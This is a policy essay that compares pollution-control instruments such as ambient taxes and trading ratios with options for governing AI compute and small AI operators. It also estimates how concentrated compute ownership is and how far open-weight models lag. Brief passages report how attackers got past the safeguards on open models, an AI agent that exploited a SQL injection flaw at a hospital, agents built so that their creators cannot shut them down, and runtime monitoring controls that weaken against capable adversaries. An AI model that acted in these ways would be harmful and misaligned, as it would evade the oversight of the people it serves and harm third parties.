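A farm that makes its cut gains $100 before costs, whatever the others do. The cut is therefore worth making for A, which would spend $40 on it, and for B, which would spend $80, but not for C, which would spend $140. The regulator gets the right result without knowing which farms acted.

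The charge works because each farm pays for the full damage from its own runoff. If the three farms split the cost of the damage equally, each would pay only $3.33 per kilogram. Farm A would then spend $40 on its cut to save $33, so it would do better to wait for the others to act. Economists call this free-riding. Segerson avoids it by letting the farms' combined payments exceed the damage.

She also considered fining everyone a fixed amount whenever the total exceeds the target. A farm would then cut its runoff to make the fine less likely. If B's $80 cut lowers the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points, the fine must exceed $800 to make the cut worthwhile. In a group so large that the same cut lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points, the fine would have to exceed $800,000.

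### What goes wrong in a group

The charge can be very unfair. If A makes its cut and B does not, damage to the lake is $100 higher than planned and every farm pays $100, including A. A wet year could lead to the same charge even if both had made their cuts. Segerson suggested varying the rates to reward polluters that make their cuts, but the regulator would first have to know which ones had.

Farms that cooperate can also cut too much. The three farms together gain $300 from any cut of 10 kilograms, so A and B could pay C to make its $140 cut, even though that cut prevents only $100 of damage. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that emissions were close to the ideal level when participants could not communicate and considerably below it when they could.

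A regulator who expects cooperation can divide the charge by the number of farms, which also makes the bills smaller. *Nonpoint source pollution* reports an experiment in which groups that could talk freely reduced their emissions under a divided charge. But if the farms don't cooperate, they will free-ride again under the divided charge, so the regulator has to guess how the group will behave before setting the rate.

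In theory the undivided charge works for a group of any size, but with many operators the bills become absurd. If 5,000 operators together caused $1 million of damage above the target, each would owe $1 million, more than the servers at a small site cost. The government would collect $5 billion. Ribaudo, Horan and Smith (1999), in *Economics of Water Quality Protection From Nonpoint Sources*, a report for the USDA Economic Research Service, add that each farmer must understand how everyone's actions affect the reading, which they think is unlikely when there are many polluters.

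### Experiments with students and farmers

Economists have mostly tested these charges in laboratories, because few governments have tried them. In *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007), each member of a six-person group chose a number in each of 25 rounds. A higher number earned the player more, up to a maximum, but also added to the group's "pollution". Without a charge, self-interested players would have produced a total of 600. The target was 150, and each player paid 0.3 for every unit the group produced above it, or received 0.3 for every unit below it.

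Average totals ranged from 151 to 197, depending on whether the players were alike and how much they knew about one another, so the charge achieved most of the intended reduction in every version. The groups captured 80% to 96% of the possible gain to society, and groups of identical players with full information captured the most.

The individual results were much worse. In the mixed groups, large players should have chosen 50 and small players zero, which would have given both the same earnings, but the large players averaged 35 to 42 and the small players 18 to 31. Even with full information, the small players earned almost twice as much as the large ones, who had cut more than their share and still paid for the excess. Some large players went bankrupt in the groups with less information. An earlier experiment, reported in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards*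 (Spraggon 1998; journal version 2002), found that players could face "hefty fines" after choosing exactly what was best for society.

Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer tried to make such a policy fairer in *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*. They put 156 students into groups of six, and each student ran an imaginary farm, choosing how intensively to farm and whether to buy a conservation technology that halved the farm's pollution. With no policy, groups produced an average of 34.2 units of pollution. Charging for the excess above 18 units reduced this to 19.5, and taking away farm subsidies instead reduced it to 19.7.

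In another version, anyone who bought the technology was certain to keep the subsidy. Students then bought it about half the time, compared with 7% without the guarantee, and average pollution was 20.0 units. But the technology was an expensive way to cut pollution, so the share of the possible gain to society that was achieved fell from 77% to 38%. Protecting careful people from a group penalty can therefore reduce the gain to society, although it may make the penalty politically acceptable.

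*Towards an Understanding of The Performance of Ambient Tax Mechanisms* (Suter and Vossler, 2014) repeated the students' exercise with dairy farmers in New York State, who also met the target as a group. Farmers with "small" imaginary firms polluted less than students in the same position, and those with "large" firms tended to pollute more. All of these experiments used small groups, so they are far from a test of 5,000 operators who have never met.

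### Group responsibility in practice

Florida has used a milder form of group responsibility to protect the Everglades. In 1994 the state began taxing cropland in the Everglades Agricultural Area at $24.89 an acre per year. Under the original schedule, the tax would rise every four years, to a maximum of $35 by 2006, unless phosphorus from the whole basin fell by 25%. Officials measured phosphorus in the ditches that collected the runoff, so they did not need readings from each farm.

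Ribaudo and colleagues thought the tax gave farmers a reason to change their practices and put pressure on neighbours who refused. They also thought there were few enough farms to keep free-riding under control. However, careful and careless farmers paid the same rate per acre, and they suggested that taxing phosphorus directly would be more efficient.

Fisheries managers use a stronger version when they set a catch limit for a whole fleet and close the fishery once the fleet exceeds it. They can add up the catch as boats land it, and they know which boats to keep in port.

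### Why a pound of runoff buys less than a pound of discharge

Trading is another way to control a total. A sewage works with a permit may find it cheaper to pay nearby farmers to reduce their runoff than to improve its own treatment. Regulators who allow this usually require more than one pound of runoff reduction for each pound the works still discharges. Letson (1992), in *Point/Nonpoint Source Pollution Reduction Trading*, calls this number the trading ratio.

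Suppose a treatment plant must remove another 100 pounds of phosphorus. Removing it at the plant would cost $50 a pound, while farmers can cut runoff for $15 a pound. If the trading ratio requires two pounds of farm reductions for each pound the plant must remove, the plant would pay for 200 pounds, spending $3,000 instead of $5,000. At a ratio of four, it would need 400 pounds, which would cost $6,000, so it would upgrade its own equipment instead of trading.

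Regulators set the ratio above one mainly because they can't be sure how much a farm's grass strips or ponds will reduce pollution. They credit the farm with an estimated reduction, and the extra pounds help make up the difference if the estimate is too high. Phosphorus from runoff is also generally harder for algae to use than phosphorus from sewage. The Tar-Pamlico basin in North Carolina set ratios of three for cropland and two for animal waste, and Dillon Reservoir in Colorado set a ratio of two.

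By 1992 these programmes had produced almost no trading. Dillon had one recorded trade, in which a sanitation district connected homes with failing septic tanks to its sewer, but the district had not done it for the credit. Treatment plants at Dillon had found cheap ways to improve their own operations. Recorded trades between piped sources and runoff sources remained rare in later years.

Permit markets have worked much better where regulators can measure what each company emits. Ribaudo and colleagues considered the American market in sulphur dioxide allowances the most successful because it greatly reduced the cost of meeting air-quality rules. They noted that regulators could not check a comparable permit for runoff.

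### Tradable permits for compute

Supporters of compute permits think AI compute can be measured, like sulphur dioxide emissions and unlike runoff, because operators already meter their machines. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes a cap on the total compute for high-stakes training runs. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Random audits and escalating penalties would deter cheating.

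The number of permits each developer needed would also depend on independent evaluators' assessment of its safeguards. If the regulator gave a developer with weak safeguards a multiplier of two, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require permits for 2 × 10²⁶. At a multiplier of one half, the same run would require permits for 5 × 10²⁵. The multiplier resembles a trading ratio, but it adjusts for expected danger as well as uncertainty, so it would require evaluators' judgment and couldn't be set by metering alone.

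Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds. His cap also applies only to training, so the 5,000 small sites that run finished models would need no permits, however much inference they performed in total.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, make the opposite choice and cover only inference. Their main aims are to save energy, reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Each company above a certain number of operations would receive free annual allowances for the power it uses:

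allowances = operations performed × benchmark power per operation × adjustment factor

If two companies each perform 100 units of computing, and the benchmark is one unit of power per unit of computing with no adjustment, each company receives 100 allowances. The first needs only 80 units of power, so it can sell 20 allowances to the second, which needs 120. Companies could also save unused allowances for later years.

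Despite the name, this system would not cap total inference. If both companies doubled their computing, their allowances would double too. Bornstein and Bedi leave the total uncapped because they fear that a strict limit would make companies turn users away or move abroad.

They nevertheless offer a proof that companies would perform fewer operations. In their model, more computing improves a company's results, but by less and less. If *a* is the running cost of an operation, *b* is the price of the allowance to cover it and *k* describes how quickly the results improve, the most profitable number of operations is:

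without permits: (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k* + 1))

with permits: (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1))

For example, if *k* is 1 and the allowance costs as much as running the operation, computing falls by about 29%.

But the proof treats each company's allowances as fixed, while the allocation formula gives a company more allowances as it does more computing. A company at the benchmark would eventually receive enough new allowances to cover any extra computing, so the allowance price would no longer discourage it from computing more. A more efficient company would receive more allowances than it needed, so it could profit from extra computing by selling the surplus. To limit the total, the regulator would have to fix the number of allowances in advance, as in a conventional cap, and accept the risk that companies would move elsewhere.

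Because the minimum applies to a company's combined operations, the rule could cover one owner of 5,000 small sites but not 5,000 independent businesses.

### What would play the part of the river gauge?

Segerson designed her charge for a regulator who can measure the total harm but not each person's contribution. AI operators can meter their own compute quite accurately, but there is no agreed measure of the total harm. A regulator who can read those meters can tax each operator and doesn't need a group charge. Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal to tax data-centre electricity at $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, under which a 28-kilowatt site running all year would pay about $12,800. The tax would discourage waste, but a hospital would pay the same amount as a fraudster with the same server.

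A regulator could instead measure harm directly, perhaps by counting cyberattacks or adding up losses from AI-assisted fraud. These figures would depend on how many victims came forward and how well they had protected themselves, as well as on criminals using servers abroad. Even an accurate figure would not be enough, because a group charge works only if the people paying it can affect the harm being measured. A hospital can't reduce fraud by transcribing fewer doctors' notes, so the charge would be another tax.

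The regulator would also need to know whom to charge. Segerson assumed that officials could usually identify the likely polluters, even if they couldn't measure how much each one polluted. Officials may not have a complete list of small AI sites, and honest operators would then pay for damage done by operators the regulator hadn't identified.

Group responsibility seems more promising for an organised network, such as a marketplace that sends customers' jobs to thousands of independently owned machines. Other companies could report attacks coming from the network, and the regulator could charge the marketplace if the total exceeded a target. The marketplace would know its members and could expel those responsible. Water trading offers a precedent. Choices' *Local Innovations in Water Protection* reports that a single "group" permit can replace the individual requirements for a set of dischargers.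 Group responsibility would not help with a law firm that runs a downloaded model on its own server and belongs to no network.

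## The case for regulating releases and uses, and leaving small operators alone

Some people would regulate how AI models are released and used rather than try to find every small AI site. They would punish people who use models to do harm, strengthen the hospitals, banks and power grids that attackers are likely to target, and require developers to test models before releasing them. A law firm with a server in its basement would have no special duties. Some supporters think controls on small operators would fail. Others think small operators do enough good that governments should leave them alone even if controls could work.

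### Why controls on access wear out

A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI can watch a few very large clusters, because training the best model costs more each year. Keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from criminals gets harder as the cost of reproducing it falls. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

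Toner therefore wants governments to prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first models with a dangerous ability and the day when almost anyone can use one. For cyberattacks the buffer may be short. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. Someone with a laptop may have to wait longer for a version small enough to run, but the owner of a site with 20 accelerators may not.

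Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also want society to adapt, by reducing the harm that a capability does after it has spread. They give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to secret files. Society can intervene at three points:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by hiding staff contact details or threatening punishment.
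- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff and limiting who can open the files.
- **Remedy** reduces the damage from a successful attempt, for instance by planting false documents among the real ones.

None of these requires anyone to know where the criminal's model was running.

Toner limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. She thinks export controls could still limit who builds the largest clusters, although they can't stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement. Her position is therefore compatible with strict rules for frontier developers.

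### What small operators offer

Privacy is the most concrete benefit of running a model on one's own hardware. Companies that host AI models usually keep records to investigate abuse. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps them for 30 days by default, though some customers can opt out, and that the standard period on Google's cloud platform is 90 days. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own server can summarise patients' notes without sending them to an outside company.

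Kryś and colleagues see a similar benefit in decentralised training. People and companies hold large amounts of data, such as conversations and car records, that they don't want to give to a big AI developer. Training methods that leave the data in place could use it to build models better suited to local needs, without the data having to leave the country.

Supporters also hope that many small operators would limit the power of a few large ones. If three companies ran every capable model, they could raise prices or cut off customers, and a government could pressure all three at once. Kryś and colleagues suggest that wide access to AI could help protect individuals and whole nations from losing economic and political power. Bernardi and colleagues add that publishing models encourages innovation and lets outsiders examine them.

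These benefits are mostly predictions, and some may be smaller than supporters hope. Small operators still buy chips from the same few suppliers and download models from a limited number of developers. Kryś and colleagues themselves expect the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, because they can quickly adopt any technique that helps their smaller rivals. A private server protects patients' records only if the hospital secures it. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls the benefits of spreading AI "immense", but warns that societies that rush into it without safeguards or resilience may be in danger.

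Kapoor and Narayanan argue on grounds of liberty, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that restrictions on a widely useful technology mostly burden people who have done nothing wrong. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because encryption mainly protects its users, while an AI model can also carry out an attack.

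### Tests before release

A developer that offers a model only through its own servers can add filters, watch for abuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Khawam (2026) emphasises in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that publishing the model ends that control. Testing therefore matters most for models that a developer plans to publish. The tests should also cover what the model can do without its safeguards, because small teams can often remove them cheaply.

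American policy has done almost the opposite. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, but the system reportedly exempts those from US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*; Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The government had still not published the rules in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

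Ending the exemption would solve only part of the problem because, as Hedlin notes, most capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American testing rule could stop American cloud companies from hosting an untested Chinese model, but a small operator could still download it from abroad. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would give honest operators a better choice, but criminals could keep using the less safe ones.

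Supporters accept that a published model cannot be recalled, and their main answer is to delay publication. A developer could first offer the model to selected organisations, then to paying customers through its own servers, and publish it only after defenders have had time to prepare. The delay helps only until another developer publishes something similar.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary tests a fairly light measure that could give defenders more time, but they oppose giving officials ongoing power to decide which models people may publish. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* goes further, arguing that restrictions on certain capabilities will sometimes be justified, including limits on who can use a model and on the resources needed to build it.

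The value of a restriction depends largely on how quickly defenders can respond. If a model finds software flaws that companies can fix within days, a long restriction adds little. But if it could help a small group make a new pathogen, and a vaccine would take a year, even a short delay could save many lives.

### Liability for harmful use

Under a use-based approach, someone who commits fraud with AI would face punishment for fraud, and a business that carelessly let its AI system injure people would have to compensate them. A law firm that used AI only to draft contracts would owe nothing, however many accelerators it had. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) prefers rules that target the misuse of specific capabilities. It argues that monitoring whole AI systems and recertifying them after every change is an indirect and often inefficient way to prevent misuse.

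Critics object that punishment comes after the harm. Bernardi and colleagues reply that the threat of punishment discourages people from trying. But it works only if offenders expect to be caught. If thieves stand to gain $10,000 and see a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty has to feel worse than losing $1 million to deter them. Criminals who attack from abroad may see an even smaller chance. The threat also does little against people who want to cause destruction whatever happens to them. And a small business cannot compensate thousands of victims with a server worth $800,000.

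Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, raise a deeper objection. Liability needs a person to hold responsible, and some decentralised systems may have no identifiable operator. Others may have a known operator who cannot stop the system. They cite Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder to more than five years in prison.

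Hu and Rong also describe Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents hold their own cryptocurrency, pay for their own computing and create new agents. The people who launched the agents cannot inspect, defund or shut them down. Since orders to an operator would achieve nothing, Hu and Rong would build limits into the shared infrastructure such systems run on.

A hospital owns its server and can unplug it, so liability could work there much as it does for other hospital equipment. Hu and Rong's objection applies mainly to anonymous operators and to agents designed to run without an owner.

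### Controls while a model runs

A company that hosts models for others can identify its customers, limit how many requests they make, block harmful answers and close the accounts of people who break its rules. Ansari reviewed 20 such controls, including monitoring (such as counting each customer's use), verification (such as signed records of an AI agent's actions) and enforcement (such as suspending a customer). He studied documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and concluded that 15 already had commercial foundations. He thought two more could be ready in two or three years and two would take five to ten years of research. He considered the last one speculative because no provider measured the energy used by each request for this purpose.

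Because a control in commercial use can still be easy to defeat, Ansari also judged how well each of the 20 would work against people with different skills and positions. The table shows how many he rated adequate.

| Skill and resources of the opponent | Against a customer | Against the operator running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a government | 3 | 0 |

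The low numbers for operators are a serious problem for this approach, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes its operator. A fraudster whose host blocks his requests can run a similar model on his own machine without the filter. Even the table's count of nine controls may be too high for that case, since Ansari based his ratings on what commercial hosts offer. He finds no shared way to monitor models run locally, and says governments would have to fall back on controlling chips. Honest small operators can still install many of the same controls themselves.

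Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person independently rated the readiness of only seven controls. The two agreed on five. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance in which 1 is perfect, was 0.74, or 0.53 when every disagreement counted equally. The second person was one step stricter on the other two controls, signed records of agents' actions and readable traces of a model's reasoning. With the stricter ratings, 13 controls would count as already in use instead of 15. The main finding would still hold, but documentation from four large companies is weak evidence of how well the controls work in practice.

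### Good-practice standards for small operators

A standard for small operators could include installing security updates, keeping records of use and limiting which tools an AI agent can reach. It could also include running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage other systems. The major hosts already support these measures, although Ansari found that three of the four left customers to set up the sandbox themselves.

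Voluntary standards for small operators would resemble voluntary farm practices, which have a poor record. Supporters can reply that operators have more reason to comply, because a hospital that secures its server mostly helps itself, while a farmer who plants a strip of grass to catch runoff mostly helps people downstream. This argument is reasonable for security measures but weaker for measures that mainly protect strangers, such as checking whether an employee is using the model for fraud.

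Governments could give small operators a stronger reason to comply, without inspecting them, by offering a safe harbour, which is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes one for open-weight models. A similar one for small operators could shield those who followed the standard from some lawsuits. Criminals would ignore the standard, so its main value would be to prevent accidents and to stop attackers from taking over honest operators' machines.

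### Hardening the targets

Defenders don't need to know who is attacking them or what hardware the attacker uses. Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the abilities of new AI models into defensive software before attackers get them, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. To guard against biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, so governments can intervene at those stages whether or not AI was involved.

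Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used the programs too, and had better access to their own systems, so software became safer. But for a time in the early internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and small government agencies at real risk. They want AI-assisted security testing for these organisations and more rewards for experts who report flaws.

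Resilience costs money and requires many agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government's record on it has been "underwhelming", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". A government could therefore exempt small operators, which is cheap, without paying for the defences meant to make the exemption safe.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

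Recent attacks provide evidence for and against this approach. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers took software that security teams had designed to test their own defences and combined it with cheap open models or with hosted models accessed through illegal resellers. The effects ranged from outages to break-ins.

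The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses and that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This strongly supports hardening targets, since a security update works equally well whether the attacker's model runs in a giant data centre or a bedroom. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

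The same attacks expose weaknesses in the other instruments. A host that checks its customers may see only the reseller's account. If hosts shut out every illegal reseller, some attackers would probably switch to open models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models were easy to overcome, and that attackers could start a new session and try again. Analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build new malware for each attack, which makes the hackers harder to identify and punish.

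In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an AI agent very basic instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, which let it send commands to a database. Defenders have known about this type of flaw for decades. Regulating releases and uses would leave small operators such as hospitals alone, but it also relies on hospitals to defend themselves, and many have neglected basic security for years.

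AI can help fix software flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But each organisation still has to install the fixes. David Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough. If he is right, governments that choose this approach will need to pay for better defences well before they see the benefits.

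## How much AI computing is leaving the giant sites

Rules for the largest developers and sites make the most sense if a few companies keep most of the world's AI compute. If ownership spreads to many others, chip registers and stronger defences matter more. The best public estimates suggest that ownership became more concentrated up to the end of 2025, but they contain very little about small operators.

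### More sites, more owners or more users

People who say AI compute is spreading may mean that companies are building more sites, that more organisations are buying their own chips, or that more customers are renting compute at the same large sites.

Google has added many sites, but they all have the same owner. A June 2026 list from Epoch AI includes 16 Google sites, from Oregon to Ohio, although some had no working chips yet. A regulator could ask Google about all of them. Colossus 2 is still one building with one owner, but it has gained users. SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes coding software, so a regulator would have more customers to check.

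The spread of AI computing can create a problem like farm runoff only if the number of owners grows and the new owners are small. A regulator could simply contact 20 new cloud companies that each built a 50-megawatt site, but if 5,000 hospitals and law firms each bought a server, it would have to find them first.

### The largest owners

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

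Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but their compute still grew because the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Even if the whole fall in share had happened that year, they would have ended it with about 2.4 times the compute they started with (3 × 29 ÷ 37).

These percentages are largely estimates based on a few disclosures. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures to divide that half among named companies. The counts of chips sold are also uncertain, with most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extending by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure. The exact rise from 63% to 71% is therefore less certain than the fact that five companies own most of the compute.

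The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but later shipments show no sign of a reversal. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPU accelerators equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 20 times the combined capacity of 5,000 sites with 20 H100s each.

The biggest sites are still growing too. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest now have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents together. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should draw 2,263 megawatts by 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 draws today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

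The share of the world's AI compute covered by Epoch AI's site database is growing, but it is not a reliable measure of concentration. In late 2025 the database had 13 large American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI compute. Its coverage was 26% in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, and it now has 99 sites. Companies built more capacity in that time, but the researchers also added sites they had not tracked before. The compute outside the database is not all in small sites, because the researchers mostly look for sites that will reach 100 megawatts, and a site half that size could hold about 36,000 H100s.

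### Who uses the compute, and for what

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI hardware five leading developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, the five were using about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents probably in operation.

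Most AI compute was therefore not used for frontier developers' work. Much of this other compute still belongs to the same large companies, so the case for regulating those developers is not necessarily weaker. Google and Meta use a lot of it to choose which advertisements and posts to show people. The remainder probably includes smaller developers' work, open-weight models and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

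Use of AI compute may also become more concentrated. In an illustration from Epoch AI, if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their joint share would rise from 20% to about 40% in two and a half years. The two companies would need enormous amounts of money to sustain that growth.

Estimates of the split between training and inference measure different things. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024. Futurum Group's *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts inference at 58.6% of spending on managed AI infrastructure in 2025, up from 26.1% in 2022. For all AI compute, AlgeriaTech cites a Deloitte estimate of an even split in 2025 and reports a projection that inference will take two-thirds in 2026. None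 of these figures is a worldwide measurement, but they all suggest that inference is growing faster than training.

That growth makes it easier for compute to spread, since small sites can run models they could not train, but it doesn't mean that compute is spreading. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, the International Energy Agency also finds that AI's energy use has shifted to inference, but notes that data centres still tend to cluster around cities and fibre networks.

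The largest companies' share of the world's inference capacity could be higher than 71% if they get the newest chips first. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure peak arithmetic, so they understate how much better recent hardware is at running agents.

### What the other 29% could contain

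The most important owners outside the big five are probably neoclouds. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also major, and Epoch AI believes there are at least dozens more. These companies increase the number of owners, but the bigger ones are easy to find. For example, CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents by March 2026.

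Other owners include national laboratories, businesses with their own servers, and "sovereign AI" projects. Governments outside the United States support the sovereign projects, but companies mostly own them. These projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch AI does not estimate how much compute businesses keep on their own premises.

Its figures do, however, allow a rough ceiling. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 29% is 5.8 million. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million, according to *Weekly*, an issue of the Chip Briefing newsletter. SpaceXAI had about 0.55 million at its two Memphis sites, and CoreWeave probably had more than that. Taking the same 0.55 million for CoreWeave gives:

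5.8 − 1.16 − 0.55 − 0.55 ≈ 3.5 million H100-equivalents

All the smaller neoclouds, sovereign projects, laboratories and businesses outside China therefore had at most about 18% of the world's AI compute between them. Small operators must have had much less, because that share also includes data centres with tens of thousands of chips.

A small share of compute can be spread across many sites. If 1% of the world's compute were in sites of 20 H100-equivalents each, there would be 10,000 of them. The 5,000 sites in the earlier example would hold only 0.5%. A regulator could leave such sites alone for now and miss little of the harm that depends on the total amount of AI activity, but their share of the total is almost irrelevant to harms that a single site could cause.

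Epoch AI's ownership data has no separate category for small sites at the network edge, close to the people who use them. These sites add no new owners if a big cloud company runs them as its own, but they add as many owners as sites if each belongs to a different shop or factory. Rental marketplaces for spare accelerators are also hard to identify in the data because rented chips are counted under their owners. The chips in a marketplace with thousands of suppliers could therefore be spread across several categories.

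Many people use open-weight models through large hosts, so the popularity of these models is not good evidence that compute is spreading either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer them alongside closed models, and Epoch AI tested some of them through two hosting companies, Fireworks and Together. Hosted models can also be cheap, so a business that only wants a lower bill may have no reason to buy a server. In July 2026 the investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that the median price of a leading open-weight model was about 15% below that of GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest cost roughly 90% less.

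Epoch AI's totals leave out gaming GPUs, so they include almost nothing about personal computers. They also omit the smaller makers of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the amount that reached China by the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, though smuggled chips may well end up in large data centres.

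### How far open-weight models trail

Most small operators can run only open-weight models, because they can't get the weights of closed ones. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by different amounts on different tests.

| What the test measured | Period | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
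| General ability, Artificial Analysis | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Cyber skills, UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

To calculate the four-month average, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in only 5% of resampled results. If the open model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. The rise from three months to four is smaller than the two-month difference between these tests, so the general gap may not have changed much. The results for cyber skills and furniture assembly come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

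The real gap is probably larger than the general averages. Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests, and open-weight models tend to score worse on private ones. Using 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds that they lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones. It also finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Closed developers also sometimes withhold their best models, so outsiders can't include them in comparisons.

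An open model that lags by only a few months can also be much less capable than the best closed model. In the June comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched the open-weight GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60.

Even if the true lag is 8 to 10 months, Toner's "adaptation buffer" would last less than a year against operators with enough hardware.

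### What fits on one machine

The operator also needs enough memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A site with twenty H100s has 1.6 terabytes, so it could hold the model with some room for working data. A gaming computer has far too little memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming GPU, has 32 gigabytes, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits.

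In August 2025, however, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run small models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in practical use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

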